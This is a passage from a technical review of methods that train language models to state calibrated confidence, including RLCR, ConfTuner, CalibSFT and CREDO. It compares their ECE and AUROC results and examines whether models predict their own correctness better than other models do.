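They tested this on a toy task in which a model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. The model trained with log loss gave the invalid answer nearly every time, so its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was zero. The model trained with squared error was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. But on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the model trained with log loss didn't collapse and reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

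In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that the problem does occur on ordinary datasets with the open model Qwen2.5 3B. They calculated that, with log loss, wrong answers get a higher reward whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. The table shows the model's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some of the source paragraphs removed.

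| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The model lost a larger share of its right answers on harder questions, as the calculation predicts, and it sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Doubling the squared error also breaks the condition above, because answers with honestly stated confidence then have a negative expected reward when $p$ is below 0.5. Log loss did little harm on the original HotpotQA, where the model was right about two-thirds of the time.

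Log loss can still work with a smaller weight. When Tan and colleagues weighted it at about 0.19, a wrong answer brought a higher reward only if the chance of being right was below about 1%, and accuracy stayed normal. *Rewarding Doubt* also uses a logarithmic reward, which, according to Damani and colleagues, caps the penalty and scores only calibration.

Rewarding calibration alone is risky for the same reason. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on squared error with no reward for correctness, it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Applying the reward only to the text after the answer kept accuracy at 62.0%, but AUROC on HotpotQA was just 0.53.

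### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and finally a confidence between 0 and 1. For each question, they sampled 32 responses and trained the model to make the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, and two-thirds of them were missing one or both of the relevant paragraphs.

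For comparison, they trained a second model on correctness alone, then trained a classifier to predict from the question and the written solution whether that model's answer was right. The six new tasks cover trivia, maths, science and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | New tasks: accuracy | New tasks: AUROC | New tasks: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
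| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. Its Brier score there was 0.21, compared with about 0.24 for stating 62% confidence in every answer, so it was only moderately good at telling right answers from wrong ones. With OLMo 2 7B, RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.24, no better than giving every answer the same confidence. On the new tasks, RLCR's average ECE of 0.21 was less than half that of correctness-only training but still large.

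When Damani and colleagues trained on maths problems instead, RLCR and correctness-only training both reached about 73% accuracy on maths, but RLCR's ECE was 0.10, against 0.26 for correctness-only training. They also tried first fine-tuning the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1. This raised RLCR's AUROC on maths from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. Much of the fall came from the model putting random numbers in its final answers to questions unrelated to maths, and adding one line to the prompt brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

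The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Without the analysis, the model trained with RLCR on HotpotQA still had an ECE of 0.09 on that dataset. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write an analysis lowered its ECE just slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea by also using confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

### ConfTuner's direct loss on percentages

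*ConfTuner*, which needs no reinforcement learning, averages the squared error over every percentage the model might write. The model answers a question once, and the program records whether it was right. If $w_i$ is the model's probability of writing $i$% as its confidence, the loss is

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Averaged over outcomes, this equals

$$p(1-p) + \sum_i w_i\left(\frac{i}{100} - p\right)^2$$

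so the best strategy is to put all the probability on the percentage closest to $p$. A model that splits its probability evenly between 0% and 100% has a loss of 0.5 whatever the outcome, while one that always writes 50% has a loss of 0.25. The answer is already fixed when the program computes the loss, so the model can't gain by answering badly.

Training used 2,000 HotpotQA questions and took about four minutes on four GPUs. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA and four datasets it wasn't trained on. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that need several unstated steps of reasoning.

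| Dataset | ECE, before | ECE, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (trained) | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.688 | 0.738 |
| GSM8K | 0.190 | 0.128 | 0.503 | 0.701 |
| TriviaQA | 0.190 | 0.039 | 0.602 | 0.682 |
| StrategyQA | 0.147 | 0.139 | 0.625 | 0.675 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.377 | 0.196 | 0.543 | 0.574 |

The method was less successful with Qwen2.5-7B, whose ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.631 to 0.421. A proper scoring rule determines the best solution but doesn't ensure that training reaches it. Llama's accuracy fell on all five datasets, by at most 4.4 percentage points.

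Llama's internal state already contained much of the information it needed before training. A linear classifier on the unmodified model's final internal state reached an average AUROC of 0.656, against 0.674 for the trained model. When the trained model had to write its confidence before answering, its AUROC was still 0.643, so much of its skill probably comes from judging the question.

The same method can train Llama to rate another model's answers. When Llama learned to rate GPT-4o's answers, its ratings had an average ECE of 0.097 and AUROC of 0.628 across the five datasets, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Most of the AUROC gain came from StrategyQA. Llama has no access to GPT-4o's output distribution, so a rater can learn to judge answers without seeing the distribution that produced them. The rater also doesn't have to report its own distribution, although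 it may use its own probability of giving the same answer to judge that answer.

### What these rewards cannot distinguish

RLCR and ConfTuner score only how well the stated confidence matches the correctness of the answer. A separate predictor whose confidence is equally accurate therefore gets the same reward as a model that reads its own output distribution.

RLCR's average reward is accuracy minus the Brier score. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model scores 0.621 − 0.21, or 0.41, and the correctness-only model with its classifier scores 0.630 − 0.22, also 0.41. On maths, the version with the classifier does slightly better than plain RLCR, at 0.58 against 0.56. The classifier is a separate network that reads only the text, so it has no access to the answering model's probabilities.

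The classifier, however, started from the same base model as the answering model, so it may encode much of the same information. Testing whether a model predicts its own correctness better than another model does requires a different kind of experiment. On the six new tasks, RLCR clearly beats the classifier. Damani and colleagues suggest that sharing internal representations with the answering process may help, but so might the written analysis or the constant adjustment to a model that is still improving. Their experiments don't separate these explanations.

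In another experiment, they trained classifiers to judge solutions with and without RLCR's uncertainty analysis. The analysis helped classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters but made little difference at 7 billion. A large enough classifier can apparently estimate from the solution alone how likely that solution is to be right.

The reward can even penalise a model for faithfully reporting its own probability. In the earlier example, where the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.35 but such answers are right only 20% of the time, stating 35% earns less on average than stating 20%.

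RLCR also encourages the model to change its output distribution. Suppose that a model's favourite answer is right 65% of the time and its second choice 35% of the time. If it gives each answer in proportion to these chances and states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is

$$0.65 \times 0.65^2 + 0.35 \times 0.35^2 \approx 0.32$$

If the model always gives the answer most likely to be correct, its expected reward is $0.65^2$, or about 0.42. The best policy is therefore to give that answer with probability 1 while stating 65% confidence. A model that did this would be perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence would not match its own output distribution.

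Real training doesn't go that far. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) drew three answers per question from an RLCR model on a harder version of HotpotQA, and 62% of the answers were distinct. Still, RLCR trains the model's stated confidence to match only its chance of being right.

The output distribution can still be informative. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, the average token probability of the correctness-only model's answers was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36, but its AUROC was 0.72, higher than RLCR's 0.69. A model could learn to read and rescale these probabilities, but the reward can't be used to tell whether it has.

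### Why training gets stuck on high numbers

Reinforcement learning improves a model by comparing responses it has produced, so the model has difficulty learning to state a confidence value it almost never writes. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*, Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three open models before any confidence training. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of the responses, even though many of the answers were wrong.

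They show that if $\pi_i$ is the probability of writing confidence value $i$, $u_i$ is its expected reward and $J$ is the average reward over all values, then the gradient for that value's logit is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes 95% with probability 0.98 and 30% with probability 0.02. The correct value gets a gradient of only 0.008. If the model wrote the two values equally often, the gradient would be 0.106, about 13 times as large. There is also an 85% chance that all eight responses in a sampled group state 95%, in which case comparing them can't show whether 30% would have been better.

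RLCR lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B during training, but the model kept stating a few high confidence values. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard maths test than on an easier one, while its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues say that AUROC did not improve during this run, but their final results show that average AUROC on eight maths tests rose from 0.719 before any training to 0.824 after RLCR.

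Their remedy, CalibSFT, fine-tunes the model on a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. The confidence targets combine success rate with correctness, and 61% of them were exactly 0 or 1, so the researchers selected equal numbers of examples for each value. They trained the model to write the target confidence for every response, but to imitate the reasoning only in correct responses.

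Starting RLCR from the CalibSFT model reduced ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on the maths tests and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight other tests. AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863 on the maths tests and from 0.694 to 0.713 on the others. Four other reinforcement learning methods also improved on both measures. CalibSFT on its own lowered AUROC outside maths from 0.657 to 0.612, so the reinforcement learning stage was necessary.

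CREDO, which Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, avoids sampling the number altogether. The researchers reserve two tokens, H and L, and take the probability of H relative to L as the confidence:

$$c = \frac{P(\text{H})}{P(\text{H}) + P(\text{L})} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_\text{H} - z_\text{L})}}$$

This number varies smoothly with the model's weights, so the program can compute exactly how to change them to reduce the squared error. When the model samples a percentage instead, the program has only the reward for the number the model wrote. Sampling also adds the number's variance to the average squared error, unless the model always writes the same number in a given context.

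ConfTuner also gets an exact gradient, while still training the model to write a percentage. However, its gradient for each percentage is proportional to the probability of writing that percentage, so it only partly avoids the problem that Wang and colleagues describe. CREDO's gradient contains the factor $c(1-c)$, which also shrinks when the confidence $c$ is close to 0 or 1.

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on code and tested it on maths. CREDO had an ECE of 0.117 and a Brier score of 0.142, compared with 0.170 and 0.186 for RLCR. When they trained on maths, CREDO's confidence scores gave 372 usable cut-offs for deciding which maths answers to trust, compared with 15 for RLCR. Among the half of each method's answers with the highest confidence, 98.6% were correct for CREDO and 95.2% for RLCR.

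CREDO also gives more weight to answers whose correctness was surprising, which may explain some of this advantage. When Fan and colleagues replaced RLCR's sampled confidence with an average over the digits the model might write, AUROC on maths rose from 0.831 to 0.852. ECE barely changed, so reading the confidence more precisely isn't enough to calibrate it.

CREDO outputs a token probability, like P(True), which users see only if the system displays it. The training target is again based on correctness, so the output doesn't measure how likely the model was to give the answer. Some of the team work at Alibaba's Qwen unit, but no model trained in these experiments had more than about 8 billion parameters.

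### Stating a probability for each candidate answer

A model may be less overconfident if it has to consider the alternatives. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, asked models to list every plausible answer with a probability, plus "None of the above" for open questions, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The answer with the highest probability counts as the model's choice. They trained models with RLCR's reward, replacing it with −1 if the total wasn't 1.

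The table compares this with ordinary RLCR for Qwen3-4B.

| Stated confidence | Multiple choice: AUROC | Multiple choice: ECE | Open questions: AUROC | Open questions: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 0.624 | 0.318 | 0.742 | 0.254 |
| A number for each candidate | 0.705 | 0.180 | 0.748 | 0.093 |

Accuracy was almost the same. Asking for a distribution had already reduced the untrained model's ECE on multiple-choice questions from 0.425 to 0.202, so much of the benefit comes from the format.

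The reward doesn't train these numbers to match the model's output distribution, though they look like one. Apart from checking the sum of the probabilities, it appears to score only the top answer's probability. If so, "Canberra 65%, Sydney 30%, none of the above 5%" would earn the same reward as "Canberra 65%, Sydney 5%, none of the above 30%", even if the model would answer "Sydney" about a third of the time.

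Puri and colleagues instead score every listed answer. Their model gives three answers with a confidence for each, and the reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be correct, the model's confidence in its first answer had an ECE of 0.01. On the harder HotpotQA, the ECE was 0.31, worse than the 0.13 for RLCR with a single answer.

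The model strongly tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. Reinforcement learning could in principle have taught it to state lower totals, but the model sampled too few of them. A "None of the above" option might have helped, since it lets a model assign probability to answers it hasn't listed and still reach a total of 1. When Wang, Ma and Liu removed that option from their prompt, the ECE of the untrained Qwen3-4B on open questions rose from 0.331 to 0.501.

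## Whether the training transfers to new subjects and new kinds of question

RLCR and ConfTuner improved stated confidence on datasets not used in training, but the model always rated one answer at a time. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) varied the kind of question as well as the subject in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B either to state a numerical confidence in one answer or to choose which of two questions they were more likely to get right, then tested the models on both tasks.

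### Correcting self-consistency for accuracy

To set the target numbers, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 1 and took the share that matched the most common answer. This is the question's self-consistency, $s$. They then worked out how often the most common answer was right across all questions in the dataset with the same $s$. The target was this accuracy, $a(s)$, plus a little noise:

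$$\hat{c} = a(s) + \varepsilon, \qquad -0.05 \le \varepsilon \le 0.05$$

In one example from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions that mostly have ten options, an answer that eight of the ten samples agree on is right only 35% of the time, so the model learns to write about 0.35 instead of 0.80. Adding noise during training didn't affect performance, but it made the numbers more varied. On TriviaQA, GPT-4.1-mini used 81 different values when trained with noise and 12 when trained without it.

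The correction requires an answer key, but whether the model answers a particular question correctly barely affects that question's target. If the model answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten, the target is its accuracy across all questions where its ten answers agree.

The training questions came from MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA. Unanimous answers were so common that the researchers discarded many of them from both the training and test sets, which left harder questions. The most common answer was right for 46% of all the GSM8K problems but only 23% of those in the test set. (Even 46% is low for this model, probably because the required answer format left no room for working.)

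GPT-4.1-mini was also trained on raw self-consistency to find out what the accuracy correction contributes. The table shows this version's results on new questions from the dataset it was trained on.

| Dataset | AUROC: untrained | AUROC: raw targets | AUROC: corrected targets | ECE: untrained | ECE: raw targets | ECE: corrected targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
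| GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The correction made no clear difference to AUROC. Accuracy generally rises with self-consistency, so replacing $s$ with $a(s)$ changes the numbers but mostly keeps their order. Calibration, however, was far worse without the correction. The model's samples agree with each other more often than they are right, so a model trained to report that agreement is overconfident.

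The size of this penalty depends on the questions. Before any filtering, raw self-consistency had an ECE of 0.08 on TriviaQA and 0.27 on GSM8K. For someone who wants to know whether an answer is right, a faithful report would therefore be only slightly less useful on ordinary trivia, but much less useful on maths problems.

The model trained on raw targets may not have been faithfully reporting its self-consistency, though. Steyvers and colleagues scored its stated confidence only against correctness. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.79 for the self-consistency scores themselves, so it may have learned signs of correctness that don't appear in ten samples. This is only weak evidence, because the two scores apply to slightly different answers.

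The untrained model's ECE of 0.75 on GSM8K also makes the improvement look larger than it would be on ordinary questions. The model answered 21% of the questions correctly but stated an average confidence of about 96%. If it had answered 46% correctly with the same confidence, its ECE would have been about 0.50.

### Results on new subjects

Steyvers and colleagues then trained each model on all three datasets together and tested it on three others. TruthfulQA, in the version they used, offers a choice between a true statement and a common misconception. MetaMedQA consists of medical questions, and the right answer to some of them is "none of the above" or "I don't know". LegalBench tests legal reasoning.

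| Dataset | GPT-4.1-mini: AUROC | GPT-4.1-mini: ECE | Llama: AUROC | Llama: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 to 0.73 | 0.10 to 0.18 | 0.66 to 0.67 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.71 to 0.75 | 0.23 to 0.18 | 0.54 to 0.71 | 0.27 to 0.09 |
| LegalBench | 0.58 to 0.63 | 0.33 to 0.20 | 0.60 to 0.64 | 0.34 to 0.08 |

Outside the subjects it was trained on, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose by about 0.05 on average, compared with 0.17 within them. The gain is real but modest, and an AUROC of 0.63 on LegalBench is still not much use for deciding which answers to trust.

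On TruthfulQA, both models became worse calibrated after training, probably because they became underconfident. GPT-4.1-mini answered 78% of these questions correctly after training, with an ECE of 0.18. If that error came entirely from overconfidence, its mean confidence would have to be 0.96, higher than before training. Such a rise is unlikely, because training sharply lowered the model's confidence on all three training subjects.

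The accuracy correction makes this kind of error likely. The relationship between self-consistency and accuracy differs between datasets, and the model can learn it only where it has graded answers. When eight of ten samples agree, accuracy may be 35% on hard questions with ten options, but it is presumably much higher on two-option questions that the model usually gets right. A model trained on the hard questions can therefore carry over its ranking of answers to a new subject and still write numbers that are too low.

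Training on one subject at a time gives a closer look at what carries over. Each cell shows GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC and then its ECE.

| Trained on | Tested on MMLU-Pro | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.52 / 0.61 | 0.53 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.41 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.68 / 0.05 | 0.61 / 0.16 | 0.78 / 0.04 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 / 0.08 | 0.76 / 0.04 | 0.71 / 0.10 |
| TriviaQA | 0.55 / 0.20 | 0.63 / 0.38 | 0.83 / 0.08 |
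| All three | 0.67 / 0.04 | 0.77 / 0.06 | 0.86 / 0.08 |

Calibration error fell in every case, but this is weak evidence of transfer because the untrained model was so overconfident that any general lowering of confidence would help. AUROC improved much less across subjects than within them, and maths training made it worse on trivia. The model trained on TriviaQA got only 6% of GSM8K problems right, down from 21%, although Steyvers and colleagues describe accuracy as very similar before and after training. Its AUROC of 0.63 on GSM8K was therefore measured on a different and much less accurate set of answers than the untrained model's.

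Other experiments also found weaker results on new subjects. In the repaired version of Cacioli's experiment, AUROC rose much less on MMLU, from 0.535 to 0.616, than on TriviaQA. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia probe stayed close to chance on GSM8K however many trivia questions they trained it on. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports inconsistent calibration gains when a confidence predictor trained on a model's internal states is transferred between factual recall, logic and maths.

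The most ambitious test of new subjects used facts that nobody could have known. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained small open models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether they knew the answer to a question. They asked the question itself in a separate conversation. They measured the result with

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{yes rate when right}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{yes rate when wrong})$$

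where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. A $d'$ of 0 means that "yes" carries no information, and Park and colleagues count 1 as moderate.

One study first taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the answers to half of a set of questions about invented events, then trained its yes-or-no reports on TriviaQA alone. On the invented events, $d'$ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. The researchers argue that the model can't have relied on familiar names, since the events don't exist. However, the model answered about half of the questions correctly. If those were mostly the ones it had been taught, it could have produced this result just by recognising them.

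### Choosing between two questions

The comparison task comes from *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025), which suggested that a model may find it easier to pick the question it is surer of than to decide whether its confidence is 85% or 90%. In Steyvers and colleagues' version, the model is given two questions, picks one and then answers both. The training label is the question with the higher self-consistency, so the model is never shown a confidence number.

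The score for the choices is how often the model picked the question with the higher self-consistency, where guessing gives 0.5. The score for the numbers is AUROC. The table shows unweighted averages over TruthfulQA, MetaMedQA and LegalBench.

| Training | GPT-4.1-mini: numbers | GPT-4.1-mini: choices | Llama: numbers | Llama: choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Numbers only | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
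| Choices only | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Each kind of training improved its own task but not the other. Training on choices did not change GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error, as expected, since the choices involve no numbers. It also did not improve AUROC, which is more surprising because AUROC depends only on how the model orders its confidence scores, and training on choices is meant to improve that ordering.

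Joint training gave GPT-4.1-mini the best results on both tasks. Much of the gain in its choices came from LegalBench, where it scored 0.71, compared with 0.58 after training on choices alone. Llama's numbers improved too, but its choices were slightly worse than after training on choices alone.

A model trained on both tasks should do well on both, so only a gain over single-task training suggests that the tasks share anything. For GPT-4.1-mini, that gain was about 0.03 in AUROC on new subjects, and there was none on the subjects it was trained on. Joint training also used more examples, and Steyvers and colleagues didn't compare it with single-task training on an equally large set, so some of the gain may come from the additional data.

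### One internal estimate or two routines

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learn the two tasks as distinct routines and not as two expressions of one uncertainty signal. Suppose instead that a model has a single internal estimate $u(q)$ of its chance of answering question $q$ correctly. It could then write the number

$$c = f(u(q))$$

and choose question 1 whenever $u(q_1) > u(q_2)$. Training that made $u$ more accurate would improve both tasks, so the failure to transfer is decent evidence that the training didn't do this.

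But training can also improve $f$, the step that turns the estimate into a number, without changing $u$. Before training, GPT-4.1-mini mostly wrote 0.85, 0.90 or 0.95, so $f$ may have been discarding most of the information in $u$. Learning to use the whole scale would raise the AUROC of the numbers without improving the choices. The two tasks could therefore use the same estimate and still need separate training.

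GPT-4.1-mini's results on GSM8K fit this explanation. Before training, its confidence numbers had an AUROC of 0.53. But when it chose which of two problems it was surer of, it picked the one it got right 75% of the time, counting only pairs where it got exactly one right. The information was evidently available before training, and training raised the AUROC of its numbers to about the same level, 0.76. The pairs were somewhat easier to tell apart because the researchers excluded those with equal self-consistency. Llama showed no such gap, with 0.62 for numbers and 0.58 for choices, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

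The main test of transfer was hard because it changed the task and the subject together. Number training added only 0.05 to GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC on the new subjects, so choice training had little gain to match. There was more to gain on the training subjects, and choice training partly transferred there. It raised the AUROC of the numbers from 0.52 to 0.60 on MMLU-Pro, about half the gain from number training, but added only 0.02 on GSM8K and 0.03 on TriviaQA. Llama's numbers got worse on those last two datasets.

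A change of output format alone is unlikely to explain the failure. *ConfTuner* trained Llama 3.1 8B on percentages and then asked it to write "high", "medium" or "low". Its average AUROC with these words was 0.651, compared with 0.674 for percentages and 0.572 for the untrained model's words. When the researchers asked it to express its uncertainty in any form and used GPT-4o to convert its hedges into numbers, AUROC was 0.682. What the model learned wasn't tied to percentages, but this was a different model with a different training method, and it was still rating a single answer.

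Timing may matter more. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, the model writes its confidence number after answering, but chooses between two questions before answering either. Finlay and colleagues argue that confidence before an answer and confidence after it estimate different probabilities, much like P(IK) and P(True). The labels in both of Steyvers and colleagues' tasks come from the self-consistency of the question, so they don't reflect this difference. But a model trained to write a number after its answer can learn to use the answer, which doesn't exist yet when it chooses between two questions. In Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang's original task, the model did see its answers before comparing the questions.

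Training does transfer between forms of question in other experiments. Park and colleagues took models trained on "do you know?" and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, an instruction absent from the training. For Qwen2.5 3B, the share of questions on which the choice between answering and replying "I don't know" matched what the model knew rose from 59.9% to 78.1%. The timing explanation would predict this, because both forms concern one question and require a judgement before any answer.

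The result also depended on the training method. Park and colleagues made many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, then moved the weights towards the copies that scored best. A copy earned one point for a correct answer and another for a correct "yes" or "no". The 3-billion-parameter model reached only 65.1% with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and didn't improve with PPO, another standard method. Steyvers and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, so their result may partly reflect the training method rather than how the models represent uncertainty.

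Transfer was uneven in other comparisons by Park and colleagues. Calibration training cut the 3-billion-parameter model's ECE from 0.733 to 0.021 but raised the AUROC of its "do you know?" reports only from 0.601 to 0.640. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to decline questions beyond its knowledge, the $d'$ of its "do you know?" reports fell from 0.44 to −0.24, which means "yes" was slightly more common when the model was wrong than when it was right.

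The clearest counterexample to the idea that training teaches distinct routines is the Delegate Game, where training Llama-3.1-8B only to answer or delegate also improved its stated confidence. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* attributes this to internal uncertainty signals that exist before training, which the model then learns to use in its reports and decisions. This could also explain the failures Steyvers and colleagues found, if their training improved the use of those signals for only one kind of output. Steyvers and colleagues leave open whether joint training makes the underlying representations more shared or just easier to express. Asking the model for its confidence number before it answers, or for its choice after it has given both answers, would at least show how much of the failure comes from timing.

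## Whether a model predicts its own correctness better than another model does

If trained confidence relies on information that only the model has, a model should predict its own correctness better than another model trained on the same graded answers. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found an advantage of only about 0.01 in AUROC, using two models that shared much of their training data. Xiao and colleagues repeated the test with Meta's Llama3-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which have the same number of layers and the same internal width, so fine-tuning should work about equally well on both.

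### Llama and Qwen predict each other

Both models answered MMLU questions in their own words, and a judge model with the answer key graded the responses. The researchers then trained all four combinations of predictor and target, each on about 10,000 graded responses. The predictor learned to write "yes" if the named model's response was correct and "no" if it wasn't. Its confidence was the probability it gave to the token "yes", as in P(True), not a percentage it stated.

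In one version of the test, the predictor sees the question and the response. In the other, it sees only the question, which makes this version a form of P(IK). Each cell gives the predictor's accuracy, then its AUROC.

| Predictor | Whose correctness | Question and response | Question alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 80.7% / 0.788 | 77.6% / 0.747 |
| Qwen | Llama | 84.4% / 0.875 | 78.2% / 0.753 |
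| Qwen | Qwen | 84.6% / 0.838 | 83.1% / 0.763 |
| Llama | Qwen | 84.4% / 0.784 | 82.8% / 0.732 |

When the predictors could see the response, Qwen was better at predicting both models' correctness. Qwen is the more accurate model, answering 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly against Llama's 78.3%. If Llama picks option C and Qwen would correctly answer B, Qwen can mark the response wrong without any information about Llama. Llama is less likely to catch the mistake because it chose C itself.

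Hiding the response removes most of this advantage, because the predictor has no answer to check and has to estimate how likely Llama is to get such a question right. Llama then predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen did so with 78.2%, so Llama gained nothing from predicting itself. However, always writing "yes" would be right about 78.3% of the time, so these accuracies are weak evidence of either model's ability to predict correctness.

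AUROC is more informative. As with Kadavath and colleagues' models, let $g$ be Qwen's general advantage as a predictor and $h$ the advantage of predicting oneself. With the question alone,

$$h - g = 0.747 - 0.753 = -0.006, \qquad h + g = 0.763 - 0.732 = 0.031$$

so $h$ is about 0.012, nearly the same as in 2022, and $g$ is about 0.019. With the response shown, $g$ is 0.07 and $h$ is slightly negative.

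The same calculation for two pairs of smaller models gives $h$ values of 0.009 and 0.005. These are no larger than the variation between training runs. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, predicted itself with an AUROC of 0.719 in one set of results and 0.730 in another. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. The three estimates with the question alone are all slightly positive, so the advantage in that setting may not be exactly zero, but it is too small to be useful in practice.

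Earlier, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, that a trained Mistral 7B was better than LLaMA-2 7B at judging whether LLaMA-2 7B's answers were correct.

A second model can help predict whether an answer is correct even without training, because it doesn't make all the same mistakes. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how improbable a second model finds the first model's answer. On MMLU, this measure predicted correctness with a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own entropy. On TriviaQA, the answering model's own probabilities were much more competitive.

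### Questions that only one model gets right

Ashuach and colleagues argue that tests like these can hide a model's real advantage in predicting its own correctness, because models mostly get the same questions right and wrong. They trained probes to predict correctness from the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, taken at the end of the question. Across all questions, probes on a model's own activations were mostly no better than probes on another model's.

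On the questions where the models differed, the probe on a model's own activations did slightly better than the best probe on another model's. This held for all three models and all three sets of factual questions. The probe typically closed about 5% of the gap between the other probe's AUROC and a perfect score. When the researchers added a 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison, the lead was still between 0.015 and 0.034. There was no such lead in maths.

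Despite this advantage, the reported leads and percentages imply that the probes on a model's own activations had an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.58 on these questions, averaged over layers. The test also somewhat favours these probes, because any information the other model's activations contain about its own success leads to the wrong prediction whenever only one of the two models succeeds.

Even so, the contrast between facts and maths makes sense. The factual answers were at most 32 tokens long, so a model may already be recalling the answer, or failing to, by the end of the question. The lead also grew in deeper layers, which fits this explanation. A maths solution could run to 2,048 tokens, and its success depends on steps the model hasn't taken yet. Xiao and colleagues' MMLU responses averaged 198 tokens and often included working for maths questions, so the models may have had little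 private information in the question-only test.

Outperforming a few other models is also a fairly weak test of privileged access. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an argument that a model has privileged access only if it is more reliable about itself than any outside process that uses the same amount of compute or less.

### One predictor for eight models

If a predictor doesn't need to be the model it is judging, it can learn from many models at once. Xiao and colleagues trained one Qwen3-8B, which they call a general correctness model, on the graded responses of eight Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B, each on the graded responses of one model.

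The table shows AUROC on MMLU when the predictor sees the question, the response and the answering model's name.

| Whose correctness | Predicted by the model itself | Qwen3-8B, trained on that model's record | Qwen3-8B, trained on eight records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.775 | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma3-27B | not reported | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.849 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.838 | 0.776 | 0.840 |

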